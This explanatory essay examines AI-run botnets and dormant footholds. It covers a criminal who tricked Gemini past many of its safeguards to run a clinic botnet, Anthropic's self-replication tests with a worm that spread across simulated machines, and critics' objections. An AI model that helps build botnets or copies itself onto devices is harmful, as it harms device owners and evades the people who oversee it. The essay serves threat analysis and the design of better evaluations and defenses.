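Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the cost argument to Sabin. He said an ordinary botnet can hijack devices at little continuing expense, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for the computers.

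The argument assumes that the AI has to keep running for the botnet to exist. In the best-documented case, the infected computers did not need any AI. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses about 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini to run a botnet of eight computers in one dental clinic between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The AI worked on the operator's side, where it wrote the control software, set up the server and fixed faults. The infected computers only fetched commands from the server and carried them out.

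The operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI wrote the rest. The six minutes in the title are the time it took to move the botnet to a new server. The infected computers did not all reconnect until more than two and a half hours after the move began, partly because the operator took a break and partly because the AI had to diagnose a fault. They stayed infected throughout, so TrendAI advises defenders who take down a server to also block its traffic and keep watching for attempts to reconnect.

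This case also gives some support to Lee's point about providers. The operator had tricked Gemini into ignoring many of its safeguards, but it still refused to write a program that would spread by itself, and the operator moved on to other work. That refusal may have limited the botnet's growth, but the operator was still able to use a commercial model for criminal activity for a month.

Mycelium, a botnet framework advertised on an underground forum, would choose suitable work for each machine after infecting it. Morag reports that the advertisement offers to sort infected machines by their processors, local AI models and stolen AI accounts. The victims would pay for the computing. The seller supplied no code, proof or count of infected machines, and further searches found nothing else about the framework. Morag considers its individual features credible because earlier malware has had most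 of them, but the advertisement is only evidence of what a criminal thinks would sell, not evidence that a working AI botnet exists.

On 12 October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models could soon copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. The company's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box cost about $55 and was too small to hold the model alone, but together they ran it slowly.

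In a separate experiment, the researchers placed an AI worm in a simulated network of eight machines. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

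| Case | Machines | Where the AI ran | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-run botnet | 8 computers in one clinic | On the operator's side | Logs of a real crime |
| Mycelium | None shown | On victims' machines or through stolen accounts, as advertised | A sales post |
| TV boxes | 15 | Across the boxes | Laboratory test without spreading |
| AI worm | 8 simulated machines | Meant to run on each machine it reached | Laboratory test |

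The worm experiment drew the most criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, the experiment was closer to the Gemini-run botnet than to a worm that carries everything it needs. In an earlier Palisade Research study, described by Euronews (2026), models broke into computers and copied themselves, but the researchers had planted flaws in those computers.

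Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because a worm that could improvise ways into devices and had no central service to shut down might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

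字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's warning, reports that four ordinary botnets the US Justice Department acted against in March 2026 had together infected more than 3 million devices. At 15 devices per copy, 3 million TV boxes could hold 200,000 copies of Anthropic's test model. But most of the infected devices were cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which probably have too little memory to contribute much.

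An AI worm would also spread slowly. 字母榜 notes that Mirai, a 2016 botnet, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day. If infections doubled every three days, roughly the pace Anthropic suggests, a worm that started on one device would take about 48 days to infect that many.

The cost argument is therefore good against a huge swarm that runs AI models continuously on hijacked devices, but much weaker against dormant footholds. An agent needs computing power to break into a machine and again to decide what to do with it. In between, a stolen password or a small program that waits for commands needs almost none. A swarm could rent or steal computing power for a short time, leave many footholds and stop running. Someone would have to repair the footholds as owners patched and replaced their devices, but not continuously.

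### What the label would change

Treating dormancy as a separate threat would change what evaluators count as a failure. Many tests score an agent on whether it completes a harmful task. By that measure, restricting commands fully protected the AgentWorm victims, although most of them still saved the planted text. An evaluator concerned with dormancy would count each saved copy as a failure. Similarly, in tests of self-copying models, a worm that gains access to a machine but can't set up a working model is scored as unsuccessful, even though it may have left a foothold that a better model could use later.

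Evaluators would also inspect the test environment after each run for new accounts, stored keys and altered files, and report which dates, languages and permissions they had varied. They would start some runs in the environment the previous agent left behind. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's experiments, small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% of the time in later generations, which had notes from earlier copies. A test that starts every run from a clean system would not detect that improvement.

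Operators would mainly change the timing of their defenses. They would inspect an agent's stored instructions before giving it new permissions or replacing its model, since either step could activate something that had been harmless until then. They would keep logs and backups for as long as an intruder might plausibly wait, rather than basing retention on how soon they usually notice an attack. After an incident, they would keep the case open until they had checked the agents' memory, skills and credentials, even if the harmful activity had stopped.

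Labeling dormancy a distinct threat would not help operators choose basic permissions. An agent that reads strangers' email shouldn't be able to delete backups, whether an attacker plans to act immediately or later. The label also wouldn't help against criminals who steal credentials as soon as a skill runs, because the theft would be over before anyone searched for a dormant foothold. And when an agent breaks into other systems just to finish its assigned task, there may be no planted rule to find, so the operator has to rely on containment.
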